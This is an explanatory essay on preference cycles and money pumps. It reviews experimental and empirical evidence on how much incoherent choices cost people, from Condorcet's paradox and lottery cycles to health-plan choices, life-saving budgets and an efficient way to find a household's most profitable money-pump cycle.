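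Three people who each have a transitive ranking can still produce a cycle when they vote by majority, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

| Person | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apples | Pears | Plums |
| 2 | Pears | Plums | Apples |
| 3 | Plums | Apples | Pears |

Suppose that in a household of three, two people prefer apples to pears, two prefer pears to plums, and two prefer plums to apples. If the household decides by majority, its choices form a cycle. One person's choices can also appear to form a cycle if her ranking varies from day to day and an observer records only which fruit she chose most often from each pair.

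It is hard to say how much of the measured inconsistency comes from pooling several people's choices. If pooling were the main cause of violations in supermarket data, we might expect larger families to have larger violations, but in the grocery study by Echenique and colleagues they had smaller ones. This is only weak evidence, since large families differ from small ones in many other ways.

Near-indifference can create cycles too. Someone who doesn't care which of three foods she gets, and chooses at random from each pair, will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cyclic. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* compared monkeys' choices between pairs of foods when they were hungry and when they were full. One monkey, Ada, made several cyclic choices when full. Asked twice to choose between apple and sweet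 potato, she took each once. A full monkey may care less about what it eats next, in which case the most frequent cycles also do the least harm.

For reasons like these, a single cycle in a record of someone's choices is poor evidence that their preferences are cyclic. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, argued that such a claim needs evidence beyond a reasonable doubt. After reconsidering the data from psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 study, the best known on the subject, they concluded that unambiguous evidence was lacking.

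Some preference cycles remain after closer checks. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes tests in which worms chose between pairs of smells. At certain doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers report that the cycle wasn't Condorcet's paradox, so differences between individual worms don't explain it. The cycle appears to be real, but that alone doesn't show whether the worms get less food because of it.

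### Would the agent pay to undo it?

An inconsistency therefore matters if the agent would give something up to undo the result, and the more it would give up, the more the inconsistency matters. The foraging animal would give up nothing, because its cyclic choices give it the best chance of survival it can get. Mr. Polite would give up nothing for another chance at the last apple. But an agent that has lost 3 units to a money pump would give up anything less than 3 to get them back. The couple who could have swapped their shopping weeks would give up as much as 6, even though neither of them was inconsistent.

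We have to look at the whole series of choices to judge whether an apparent inconsistency is a mistake. An agent in a money pump is willing to pay for every swap, so its willingness to pay for another swap doesn't show that the previous one was a mistake.

Whether a choice was a mistake also depends on what the agent knew when it chose. An animal with 10 units that goes to C and meets a predator would much rather be somewhere else, but C was still its best choice.

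Finally, the agent has to know what its choices cost. The traveller who overpaid by 2 for her ticket won't ask for the money back if nobody tells her that the next window was cheaper.

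## How often does a real environment offer a money pump?

An agent can have a genuine preference cycle, one whose results it would pay to undo, and never lose money because of it. The agent loses money only if it receives the right offers, and it loses a lot only if six conditions hold at once.

### What a pump needs

- The agent can get every option in its cycle, one after another. Someone might rank surgeon, judge and concert pianist in a cycle, but nobody can trade one of these careers for the next every few months. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats this as a substantial assumption, because some outcomes can't follow one another in the required sequence.
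- The offers come in the harmful order. An agent that holds A, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, has to meet C first, then B, then A. If B comes first, it refuses.
- Each swap has a price, and the agent is willing to pay it.
- The agent's preferences stay the same until the round is complete.
- The agent doesn't notice what is happening in time to stop.
- The sequence repeats, because a single round costs no more than three payments, which may be small. *Money pumping*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes strong pumps, which can start again at once, from weak ones, which can take money only once for each situation of the right kind. Such situations may recur regularly or never.

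These conditions are unlikely to all hold by accident. The table uses invented figures for an agent that receives three offers, one for each item in its cycle. The figures assume that the conditions are independent and that the agent has a 50% chance of accepting the price of each swap.

| Condition | Offers arrive by chance | One trader makes the offers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can get all three options | 1/2 | 1 |
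| The offers come in the harmful order | 1/6 | 1 |
| The agent will pay for all three swaps | 1/8 | 1 |
| Its preferences stay the same | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| It doesn't notice in time | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **One full round** | **1/240** | **2/5** |

Only the 1/6 is more than a guess, because three offers can come in six orders and only one order takes the agent through the whole cycle. For a second round, the agent already has access to the options, but the other conditions must hold again. The probability of two rounds is therefore 1 in 28,800 if the offers arrive by chance, and 4 in 25 if a trader makes them.

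The trader does so much better because he stocks all three items, chooses the order and sets the prices, rather than relying on luck for each. But he has to know the agent's preferences. If he has to guess the prices, and the agent again has an even chance of accepting each one, his chance of completing a round falls from 2 in 5 to 1 in 20. So the frequency of pumps depends mostly on how often an agent deals with someone who both controls what it is offered and knows what it wants.

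### Designing a cycle

Someone who chooses which options to offer an agent may even be able to create the preference cycle. For example, three lotteries might each pay one of three amounts with equal probability: A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, and the same is true of B against C and C against A. Anyone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay the higher amount will therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though all three pay 5 on average.

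This is an instance of the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used the paradox to design pairs of lotteries over which people's preferences might cycle. They were looking for cycles, not trying to take anyone's money. A trader could use the same method, but he would still need customers who judge lotteries this way and will pay to swap them.

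### Pumps for other kinds of incoherence

Violations of the other axioms are often harder to exploit. Someone who can't rank an apple against an orange, or an orange against a slightly worse apple, might trade her apple for the orange and then the orange for the worse apple. But she has no positive reason to accept either trade. If she tosses a coin each time, she makes both trades a quarter of the time. If she stops after the first, the trader has only swapped an orange for an apple. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls such pumps implausible as exploitation schemes.

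The pump for violations of independence requires more of the trader. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She has a ticket with a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million, so her overall chance of the prize is one in three. A trader announces that if she reaches the coin toss, he will offer her $1 million in place of it. She knows she would accept, and that this would leave her with a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than her original ticket. She will therefore pay him now to withdraw the offer.

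This follows the construction in *Money-Pump Arguments* and does exploit her. But to collect his fee, the trader must find someone with such a ticket, reach her before the first draw, and convince her that he is ready to pay $1 million. Once the lottery is over, he needs another lottery to repeat the trade.

### Going round a cycle by chance

Chance can take an agent round a cycle of preferences without anyone arranging it, so cycles may do significant harm even if exploiters are rare.

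Suppose a customer ranks three phone contracts in a cycle, and each month she sees an advertisement for one of the two she doesn't have, chosen at random. She likes one of these more than her own contract and the other less, so on average she switches every two months. After an average of six months, she is back with her original contract and has paid three switching fees. The order of the offers made a full round very unlikely in the table, but it hardly matters here, because she ignores offers she likes less and eventually sees the one she prefers.

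The reply therefore works where offers keep coming, but only if nothing better is available. Suppose there is a fourth contract that she prefers to all three, and she is equally likely to see an advertisement for any contract she doesn't have. Each time she switches, she is as likely to leave the cycle for good as to take the next step in it. Her chance of completing a round is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 8. With nine such better contracts, it is 1 in 1,000. If offers arrive at random, a cycle is unlikely to cost her much unless it is among the best options she can get.

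*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) discusses another way to do without an exploiter, which Gustafsson proposed in 2013. If the agent must choose once from all three options, it will prefer some other option to whichever one it picks. Levy objects that preferences between pairs don't determine what someone wants from a set of three. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home, because staying at home when he could be climbing would seem cowardly. Offered all three, Maurice can happily choose Rome.

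If Levy is right, an agent can have cyclic preferences when it sees two options at a time and lose them when it sees all three. The phone customer might stop switching if she saw the contracts side by side. Levy concludes that cyclic preferences rarely force an agent into a choice it can't be satisfied with, but he supports this with examples such as Maurice's rather than a count of how often it happens.

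### What the philosophers doubted

Philosophers have given several reasons not to worry about money pumps, only some of which concern how often pumps occur. David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, remarked that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that we can refuse to do business with any we see coming. He still thought it irrational to be vulnerable to a Dutch book, because that means having contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

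Frederic Schick doubted in 1986 that a money pump would work, because the victim would catch on. As Levy describes it, a man who has paid for two swaps may "get the drift" and refuse the third. This would protect him from repeated rounds, but he would already have paid twice and be holding something he likes less than what he started with. To avoid that, he would have to stop after the first swap.

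Even seeing the scheme from the start doesn't always help. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes a pump that works on an agent that knows the whole plan in advance. The exploiter makes three offers, at 1 unit each, and repeats any offer the agent refuses. The agent starts with A, and what it ends up with depends only on how many offers it accepts:

| Offers accepted | The agent ends with |
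|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C, less 1 unit |
| 2 | B, less 2 units |
| 3 | A, less 3 units |

The agent prefers each row to the one above it, but it would rather keep A than pay 3 units and end up with A again. It knows that it will accept the last offer whatever it did earlier. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it one row higher in the table, which it likes less, so it accepts. It accepts the first offer for the same reason. It ends up accepting all three offers and losing 3 units, as it had foreseen.

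If a refusal ended the trading, the same agent would take C for 1 unit and stop. So whether foresight protects the agent depends on the environment. A salesman who never returns after a refusal can't run this pump, but a shop that keeps the same three items in stock might be able to.

*Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (Levi, 2002) argues that money pumps don't prove that cyclic preferences are irrational. On Rabinowicz's reading of Levi, an agent facing the repeated offers can't decide at the start to refuse all three, because it can predict its later choices but not control them, so it never chooses an option that is dominated by another available at the time. Levi compares the payments to a tax on cyclic preferences.

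Arkes and colleagues cite Schick and Levi to support the view that money pumps are highly implausible. But the argument that Rabinowicz reports from Levi is about whether it is irrational to pay in a money pump, not how often anyone pays or how much.

Rabinowicz replies to Levi that an agent still pays if it makes the three choices one at a time, even when it has the power to settle them all at once. In his view, then, pumps give us a reason to avoid cyclic preferences if we want to make our decisions one by one. He adds that deciding on whole packages of opportunities is often costly and inconvenient, especially when the opportunities are spread over time. If so, agents that decide one choice at a time are common, and any shortage of pumps must be due to the other conditions. Rabinowicz and Levi agree that it would be unreasonable to avoid the tax at all costs.

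### Searching for a victim

Arkes and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find people who had lost money through incoherence. They searched a database of academic articles for "money pump" or "Dutch book" together with words beginning "transitivit" or "intransitivit", and found 107 articles. They checked the titles and abstracts, and read the whole article if anything suggested that it had tested the risk of exploitation. They did not find "a single demonstration of a person becoming a money pump", by which they meant someone whose intransitive choices among three or more options led others to exploit them continually.

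They ran similar searches for other kinds of incoherence:

- Preference reversals, where people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another: 1,036 articles, of which four tested whether reversals cost people anything. In these four, arbitrage (trading against the inconsistency for profit) reduced the number of reversals or their cost.
- Framing, where people choose differently when the same options are described differently: 11 articles from the database search, none of which demonstrated a cost. Arkes and colleagues also went through the relevant references in a 1998 meta-analysis and the 237 later articles that cited it. They found one group of studies with an indirect measure of cost, in which business students negotiated and the number of deals they reached could affect their grades.
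- Irrelevant alternatives, where adding a third option reverses someone's choice between the first two: 200 publications, none of which demonstrated a cost.

In October 2011, one of them also asked the roughly 1,000 researchers on the Society for Judgment and Decision Making's mailing list for cases where incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. The request brought in ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one was worth a closer look. In that 2004 study by Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, people placed hypothetical bets as if two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found something similar with real payoffs in 1983. If the payouts are equal, betting on both events together is a dominated choice, because that bet wins only when a bet on either one would also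 win. Neither study tested whether people would keep making such bets if someone exploited them.

Arkes and colleagues emphasise that the lack of evidence for costs of incoherence does not show that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to need testing, or they may have looked for costs, found none and been unable to publish the result.

The first explanation is strong. An experiment that only asks people to choose between pairs of options can reveal a cycle, but nobody can lose money to a pump in it. Few studies seem to go further. In the search on preference reversals, only 4 of 1,036 articles measured a cost. At the same rate, we would expect 0.4 of the 107 articles on money pumps to have measured a loss, and there would be about a two-in-three chance that none had. The search on money pumps could therefore easily have found no losses even if every cyclic chooser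 lost money when tested. This is only a rough estimate, because articles that mention money pumps may be more likely than others to test for them.

The search terms could also have missed relevant studies. A marketing study of customers who pay to leave a phone company and then pay to come back would probably mention neither pumps nor transitivity in its abstract. The review also required continual exploitation, which excludes anyone who went through a cycle once, lost a little money and stopped. It is therefore good evidence that psychologists had not documented a money pump operating on people, but much weaker evidence that people don't lose money through their inconsistencies.

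### Since the review

No experiment since the review appeared in 2016 seems to have exposed people to a money pump with three or more options and measured their losses. There also seems to be no published estimate of how often people face situations where they could be money-pumped.

People searching informally for real money pumps have disagreed about what counts as one. In *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a LessWrong discussion, contributors suggested gamblers who bet their winnings again. One objection was that these gamblers get something out of each round, such as excitement. Another contributor replied that the victim of a money pump also gains something from every trade, which is why the victim agrees to it. Gamblers may lose steadily without having a preference cycle, so their losses alone don't show that they are being money-pumped.

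The same discussion quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who noted in his dissertation that "we never hear about people who get money pumped". He considered the explanation that nobody offers people the necessary trades, but found it more plausible that people don't act on their preferences as inflexibly as the argument assumes.

To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know both how often people receive such offers and how often they complete a round. A phone company's records might show which customers had paid to leave a contract and later paid to return to it, but not how many others had refused the same offers, or whether those who came back had simply changed their minds.

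## What does inconsistency cost when nobody exploits it?

An agent that values the same thing differently in different places can lose money even if it never meets a trader or trades in a cycle. Suppose a commuter pays 30 for a taxi on Mondays to save an hour's walk, but queues for an hour on Fridays to save 10 on her groceries. If she walked on Mondays and skipped the queue on Fridays, she would have the same amount of free time and 20 more to spend. If she then spent 10 of that to skip another hour-long queue, she would have more time and more money than she has now.

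Whatever an hour is worth to her, at least one of her choices is a mistake. If an hour is worth more than 10, she shouldn't queue, and if it is worth less than 30, she shouldn't take the taxi. The taxi driver and the grocer charge everyone the same prices and don't need to know anything about her preferences.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, gives a similar example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 1 orange and only 5 apples, because she bought oranges for 4 apples each and sold them for less. The three trades could have been with strangers who never met. Yudkowsky argues that if no set of relative prices fits an agent's trades, the agent could have rearranged them to end up with more of at least one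 good and no less of any other. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the broader claim that all incoherent agents waste resources.

### Why small inconsistencies cost little

How much an agent wastes depends on how far apart its exchange rates are. Suppose a farmer has two identical fields and spends 100 on each, divided between seed and fertiliser, which both cost 1 a bag. She values a field with x bags of seed and y bags of fertiliser at ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra bag of either adds less than the one before, and the best split is 50 of each. But she uses more seed on one field and more fertiliser on the other.

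We can measure the waste by finding the smallest budget that, split evenly, would have given her the same value.

| Seed/fertiliser on the two fields | Value of a bag of fertiliser, in bags of seed | Budget per field that would do as well | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 and 45/55 | 1.22 and 0.82 | 99.5 | 0.5% |
| 60/40 and 40/60 | 1.50 and 0.67 | 98.0 | 2.0% |
| 70/30 and 30/70 | 2.33 and 0.43 | 91.7 | 8.3% |
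| 90/10 and 10/90 | 9.00 and 0.11 | 60.0 | 40.0% |

At 60/40, for example, the farmer uses 100 bags of seed and 100 of fertiliser on the two fields together. She could have done equally well with 98 of each and kept two of each for something else.

The formula behind the table is short. If she puts 50(1 + t) bags of one input and 50(1 − t) of the other on a field, the field is worth ln[2500(1 − t²)] to her. Splitting a budget B evenly would be worth ln(B²/4). The two are equal when B = 100√(1 − t²), so the share she wastes is

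1 − √(1 − t²), or about t²/2 when t is small.

If she doubles a small error, she therefore wastes about four times as much.

We can see why by correcting the error one bag at a time. At 55/45, the farmer can move a bag of seed to the field that is short of it and a bag of fertiliser the other way. Each swap improves both fields, but by less than the one before, and after five swaps no further swap helps. At 60/40 she needs twice as many swaps, and the average swap gains about twice as much.

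Economists call losses of this kind second-order, and George Akerlof and Janet Yellen discussed them in 1985. These losses arise when the payoff varies smoothly around the best choice, so that a small deviation in any direction reduces it very little.

The figures also depend on an even split being best. If each field were instead worth 0.55 ln x + 0.45 ln y, the best split for both would be 55 bags of seed and 45 of fertiliser. The farmer would then waste nothing on the field where she uses that split and about 2% on the other. Her average waste would be 1% instead of 0.5%, even though her choices were the same.

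Small inconsistencies can still cause large losses in two situations. One is when the trade-off isn't smooth. The commuter can't correct her mistake a little at a time, so she loses the whole difference between her two prices for an hour. If the difference were half as large, she would lose half as much, not a quarter as much.

Small losses can also become large when they compound. A farmer who wastes 0.5% of the budget for each field wastes 0.5% of her total budget, however many fields she has. But if the output of each step in a process is the budget for the next, an agent that wastes 0.5% at every step will have lost 39% after a hundred steps.

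### Two drivers who keep changing places

An agent can also be inconsistent over time, pursuing one goal today and another tomorrow. Katja Grace describes this in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). If two people with different destinations keep taking the wheel from each other, they will make less progress in any direction than either would alone. Grace also imagines a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts everything outside its main business.

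Suppose the two drivers cross open country at 60 km an hour for ten hours, changing places every hour. One drives north and the other drives east. They end up 300 km north and 300 km east of where they started, or 424 km away in a straight line. They could have driven there directly in about seven hours, so they wasted 29% of their time. If they had driven north-east for the full ten hours, each would have got further in the direction they wanted.

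The waste again depends on how much the drivers disagree. If their directions differed by 10 degrees, they would waste 0.4% of their time, and at 60 degrees they would waste 13%. If one wanted to go north and the other south, they would waste all of it.

The drivers lose nothing by changing places, but the company probably would lose money by changing chief executives. Each new chief executive might hire a textile team or pay to dismiss one. These costs depend on how often the company changes course, so three chief executives who disagree only slightly could still waste a lot of money if each reorganised everything.

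A round trip isn't always a waste. As Grace (2021) points out elsewhere, someone who pays to fly to Paris and back may simply have wanted to spend time in Paris. The drivers' detour is a waste only because they care about where they end up and not about the route.

### A hospital with no fixed price for a life

The stakes are higher when the agent is spending money to save lives. In Yudkowsky's main example, a hospital administrator named Robert has a budget of $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible.

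| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train nurses to insert central lines hygienically | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| Buy a dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Buy a liver transplant for a boy called Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, he saves 1 life when he could have saved 30 for the same money. If he is saving as many lives as he can, there is some price per life where he accepts the options that cost less and rejects those that cost more. If no price fits his choices, he could save more people by moving money from an option that costs more per life to one that costs less.

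This argument works even if Robert doesn't care about money and has no price in mind. He could get the same result by rearranging his spending until he can't find a way to save anyone else. Large options can be exceptions, since he may have to turn down an excellent one that costs more than his whole budget.

The argument also holds if Robert doesn't value all lives equally. He might consider one child as important as five elderly people. But if he uses that rate in one decision and a different rate in another, he could have saved more people in one group without saving fewer in the other.

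Yudkowsky took Johnny's case from an experiment published in 2000, in which most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the choice. If real administrators expect that reaction, they may avoid comparing the options and so never discover how many more people they could save.

### How many more lives could the same money save?

Researchers have tried to measure this kind of waste for the United States. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collects published cost estimates for 587 interventions that prevent early deaths, some of which saved more money than they cost. The median estimated cost per year of life saved was $19,000 in medicine, $48,000 in injury prevention and $2.8 million in the control of toxic substances.

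Tammy Tengs and John Graham, two of the researchers, then estimated what the country was losing because of these differences. They had national figures for 185 of the interventions and asked experts how widely each was used. According to Tengs's 1997 account for the think tank NCPA, the 185 interventions cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would have saved 1.23 million years, more than twice as many.

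The result became famous in another form, which the legal scholar Heinzerling (2002) reports and disputes in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*. Tengs and Graham calculated that the better allocation would save another 60,200 lives a year, or save as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less. That saving is larger than the $21.4 billion the country was spending, presumably because some of the interventions save more money than they cost.

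Tengs gives an example of how moving a small sum might save many years of life. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of these babies weren't being screened. Controlling radioactive emissions at plants that refine phosphorus cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. If $45,000 moved from the phosphorus plants to screening, the babies would gain a total of 192 years of life, while the people near the plants would lose a total of about three days.

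She also tried out different spending rules on ten interventions, keeping the total budget at about $210 million.

| How the money is spent | Years of life saved |
|---|---|
| Existing pattern | 7,645 |
| Interventions that save the most years first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest interventions first | 8,367 |
| Interventions that affect the most people first | 8,999 |
| Most cost-effective interventions first | 9,325 |

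Tengs uses this exercise to argue for cost-effectiveness, but all three cruder rules also did better than the existing pattern, and the best of them achieved about 80% of the possible improvement. In this small example, much of the benefit came from following a sensible rule consistently, even if it wasn't the best.

Heinzerling argues that Tengs and Graham reallocated money that nobody was spending. Of the 185 interventions, 90 were environmental controls that would have been the responsibility of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had implemented only 11 of them. But Tengs said that the study treated only 20 of the 185 as completely unused, so it must have treated at least 59 controls that the agency never implemented as if someone were paying for them. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, some of these controls might have been partly in use anyway. Heinzerling finds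 it implausible that firms would have adopted such expensive measures voluntarily.

The list also includes some interventions more than once, with different cost estimates. The emission control at phosphorus plants, which Tengs used as an example of bad value, appears five times. The study also counts only years of life, so it leaves out non-fatal illnesses and damage to wildlife that a control may prevent. If people care about these things, some of the money that seems wasted is buying something they want.

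These objections have less force within medicine. The country really was spending about $253 million a year on heart transplants, at $158,000 per year of life saved, nearly 700 times the cost per year of life saved through sickle cell screening. But screening all the remaining babies would take only $45,000, and the waste is limited by how much money the better option can use, however far apart the two exchange rates are.

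It is also doubtful that incoherence caused these losses. In the United States, hospitals, drivers, firms and government agencies make separate decisions about spending on transplants, seat belts and emission controls, and each could be consistent while their combined spending is wasteful. Ignorance probably contributed too. The 1995 study gives two estimates of what a ban on one kind of home insulation costs per year of life saved, $11,000 and $220,000. An administrator who relied on the wrong one could waste a lot of money while valuing every life at the same price.

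### Deciding one gamble at a time

The cause is easier to identify when one person makes all the decisions on a single sheet of paper. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make a pair of choices between a sure amount and a gamble. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment with these amounts:

| | Sure amount | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
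| First choice | A: gain £2.40 | B: 25% chance of gaining £10, otherwise nothing |
| Second choice | C: lose £7.50 | D: 75% chance of losing £10, otherwise nothing |

Many people prefer to play safe with gains and take risks to avoid losses, so they choose A and D. Together, these give them a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. B and C would have given them a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50. A and D is therefore a dominated combination, worse by 10p whether they gain or lose.

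In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, 60% of participants chose the dominated combination, A and D, when small amounts of real money were at stake, and 73% chose it with large imaginary amounts. Rabin and Weizsäcker found lower rates among 190 people, mostly students, at a London laboratory. There, 28% chose it with real money, 34% with imaginary money at the same stakes, and 54% with imaginary stakes a hundred times larger. In a survey of the general US population, with imaginary stakes of up to $1,000, 66% chose it.

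People who choose this way bracket narrowly, which means they make each decision as if it were the only one. Like the commuter, they also use two exchange rates. D is the same gamble as B with £10 taken off every outcome. B is worth £2.50 on average, so someone who takes A instead gives up 10p on average to avoid the risk. D costs £7.50 on average, the same as C, so in the second choice she could avoid the risk for nothing by taking C, but she takes D.

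Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that anyone who brackets narrowly will pick a dominated combination in some pair of unrelated choices, unless she has constant absolute risk aversion. Someone has constant absolute risk aversion if the amount she would give up to avoid a gamble stays the same when we add a fixed sum to all its outcomes. If that amount changes, her loss can be nearly as large as the change. Even someone who mostly considers her choices together can pick a dominated combination if she gives a little weight to each one separately.

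The proof shows that such pairs of choices exist, but Rabin and Weizsäcker say they haven't measured how often people face them or how much people lose. In the laboratory, the mistake was common but cost little. If 28% of people lose 10p, the average loss is less than 3p per person, on gambles with stakes of £10. In one survey question, about 40% of people chose a combination that was worse by $75 on average. That would be an average loss of $30 per person, on gambles with outcomes of up to $1,600, but no money changed hands.

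To find out why people made the mistake, Rabin and Weizsäcker showed other participants the four possible combinations with the amounts already added up. Nobody in the laboratory chose A and D, and in the survey the rate fell from 66% to 6%. People therefore clearly preferred other combinations to A and D, and those who made the two choices separately had all the information they needed to act on that preference. They made the mistake because they didn't add the choices together, which is good evidence that inconsistency can cause a loss without ignorance.

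Confusion could still explain some of the other results. In another survey question, half of the participants chose a dominated combination when the choices were separate, but 29% chose it even when the amounts were added up. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this. If confusion was equally common in both versions, narrow bracketing caused less than half of the mistakes on that question.

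### Paying more for the worse health plan

People also make dominated choices with larger sums of real money. Many US employers let staff choose between health insurance plans with different deductibles. A deductible is the amount an employee pays for treatment each year before the insurer starts to pay. Suppose one plan costs 2,000 a year and has a deductible of 500, while another costs 1,200 and has a deductible of 1,000. Both cover the same treatment, and the insurer pays everything above the deductible.

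| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with the low deductible | Total cost with the high deductible | Extra paid for the low deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 1,700 | 800 |
| 1,000 or more | 2,500 | 2,200 | 300 |

An employee who chooses the low deductible pays at least 300 more than she would with a higher one, however ill she is. Caution can't justify the choice, because she pays more even in the worst year.

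Real menus often contain dominated options. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor examined a survey of US firms that offered both a high-deductible plan and a lower-deductible one. At 65% of the firms, an employee's maximum possible spending for the year was lower with the high-deductible plan. They estimate that the high-deductible plan financially dominated the other at roughly half of the firms.

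Many employees choose the dominated option. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) cites Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) among the studies that found people overpaying for their cover in this way. It compares this with another common mistake, saving too little in a pension to get the employer's full matching contribution. If an employer matches every dollar, an employee who could afford to save another $500 a year but doesn't gives up $500 of the employer's money each year.

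The employee who chose the low deductible was choosing between two fixed prices, and she pays the difference every year until she changes plan. Losses like these aren't second-order, as they would be for a small deviation from a smooth optimum.

Her choice could have several causes. She may be bracketing narrowly, comparing the deductibles but forgetting to compare the premiums. She may not know what a deductible is. Or she may have no savings and prefer paying another 800 in small monthly amounts to risking an extra bill of 500 in January. In that case, the plan is dominated only if we ignore when she has to pay.

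One way to distinguish these causes is to show her the total costs in the table, as Rabin and Weizsäcker did with their gambles. If she switches plans, she was either bracketing narrowly or missing information. If she doesn't, she may care about something the table leaves out.

Another way is to look at her other financial decisions. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* uses four years of records from a large public university and a survey of its employees to study how mistakes about health plans and pensions are linked. If the same people make both mistakes, a dislike of large medical bills can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't make anyone turn down pension contributions. They might instead have trouble understanding their benefits or finding time to compare them. An adviser could then save them money by explaining the options, but making their preferences more consistent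 wouldn't help if they still believed the plan with the lower deductible was cheaper.

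## Does it pay to exploit an inconsistent agent?

Profiting from an agent's inconsistency has costs. The exploiter has to find out what the agent prefers, stock the goods it will ask for, and present offers to it. He also has to stop rivals from offering it something better, and recover all his costs before the agent realizes it is being exploited.

Suppose a trader spends 20 units learning an agent's preferences, then takes 3 units each time the agent goes round its preference cycle. Each round costs him 1 unit in storage and delivery, so he makes 2. If the agent has an even chance of catching on after each round, the trader can expect two rounds, which earn him 4 units and leave him with an overall loss of 16. He needs ten rounds on average to break even, so the chance that the agent catches on after each round can be at most 1 in 10.

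The supermarket data from Echenique and colleagues suggest that the margins would be thin in practice. A trader who made $12.80 a month from each of the 396 inconsistent households, for about six months each, would have earned about $30,000 over the two years, before costs. That would have required about 2,400 deliveries of a month's food, and the trader would have lost money on any delivery that cost more than $12.80.

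An exploiter's prospects improve if many agents share the same inconsistency, because he can learn their preferences once and use that knowledge on all of them, as he might with many copies of one AI system. But rivals can do the same, and competition can take away his profit. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who believes that eating an apple will save her life and would pay $10 million for one. If shops compete to sell apples, she pays the same price as everyone else, so her mistake costs her nothing. But if she believes that only apples from one particular farm will save her, and the farmer knows this, he can charge her far more.

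### Finding the most profitable cycle

A trader can find the most profitable cycle among a household's 26 purchases without examining all of the about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, just as a route planner can find the fastest way from Paris to Rome without listing every route.

In a 2013 comment on Echenique and colleagues, Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock, Bart Smeulders and Frits Spieksma showed that the mean and median of the money pump index over all of a shopper's cycles are hard to compute, which makes them impractical for large datasets. The maximum and minimum are easy to compute, because the time required grows only as a power of the number of purchases. A trader who wants the best cycle therefore has an easier problem than a researcher who wants to know how inconsistent a household typically is.

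Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three purchases that is small enough to solve by hand.

| Purchase | Spent | Saving if she had bought basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | – | 3 | −4 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 2 | – |

To test whether any cycle yields more than 20%, we subtract 20% of the spending on each purchase from the savings in its row. We leave out the −4 because it can't be part of a GARP violation. The step from purchase 1 to basket 2 leaves 3 − 2.2 = 0.8, and the step from purchase 2 to basket 1 leaves 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. Their sum is positive, so this cycle yields more than 20%. At 25%, the same two steps add up to exactly zero and every other cycle has a negative sum, so the best cycle yields 25%.

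With 26 purchases, there are 650 possible savings. A standard method can test for a loop with a positive total in roughly 17,000 steps by building long routes out of the best shorter ones. A laptop can run twenty such tests almost instantly, and because each test halves the range of possible answers, together they find the best rate to within about one part in a million.

Using the same supermarket data, Kader found that a household's most profitable cycle was worth, on average, 9.4% of the spending in it, compared with 6.1% for the average cycle and 3.4% for the least profitable. Choosing the most profitable cycle rather than an average one would raise the trader's takings from about $13 to about $20 for each month in the cycle. Kader also shows how to estimate the mean in seconds by sampling random orderings of the purchases. This estimate is almost the same as the one Echenique and colleagues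 got by looking only at cycles of up to four purchases.

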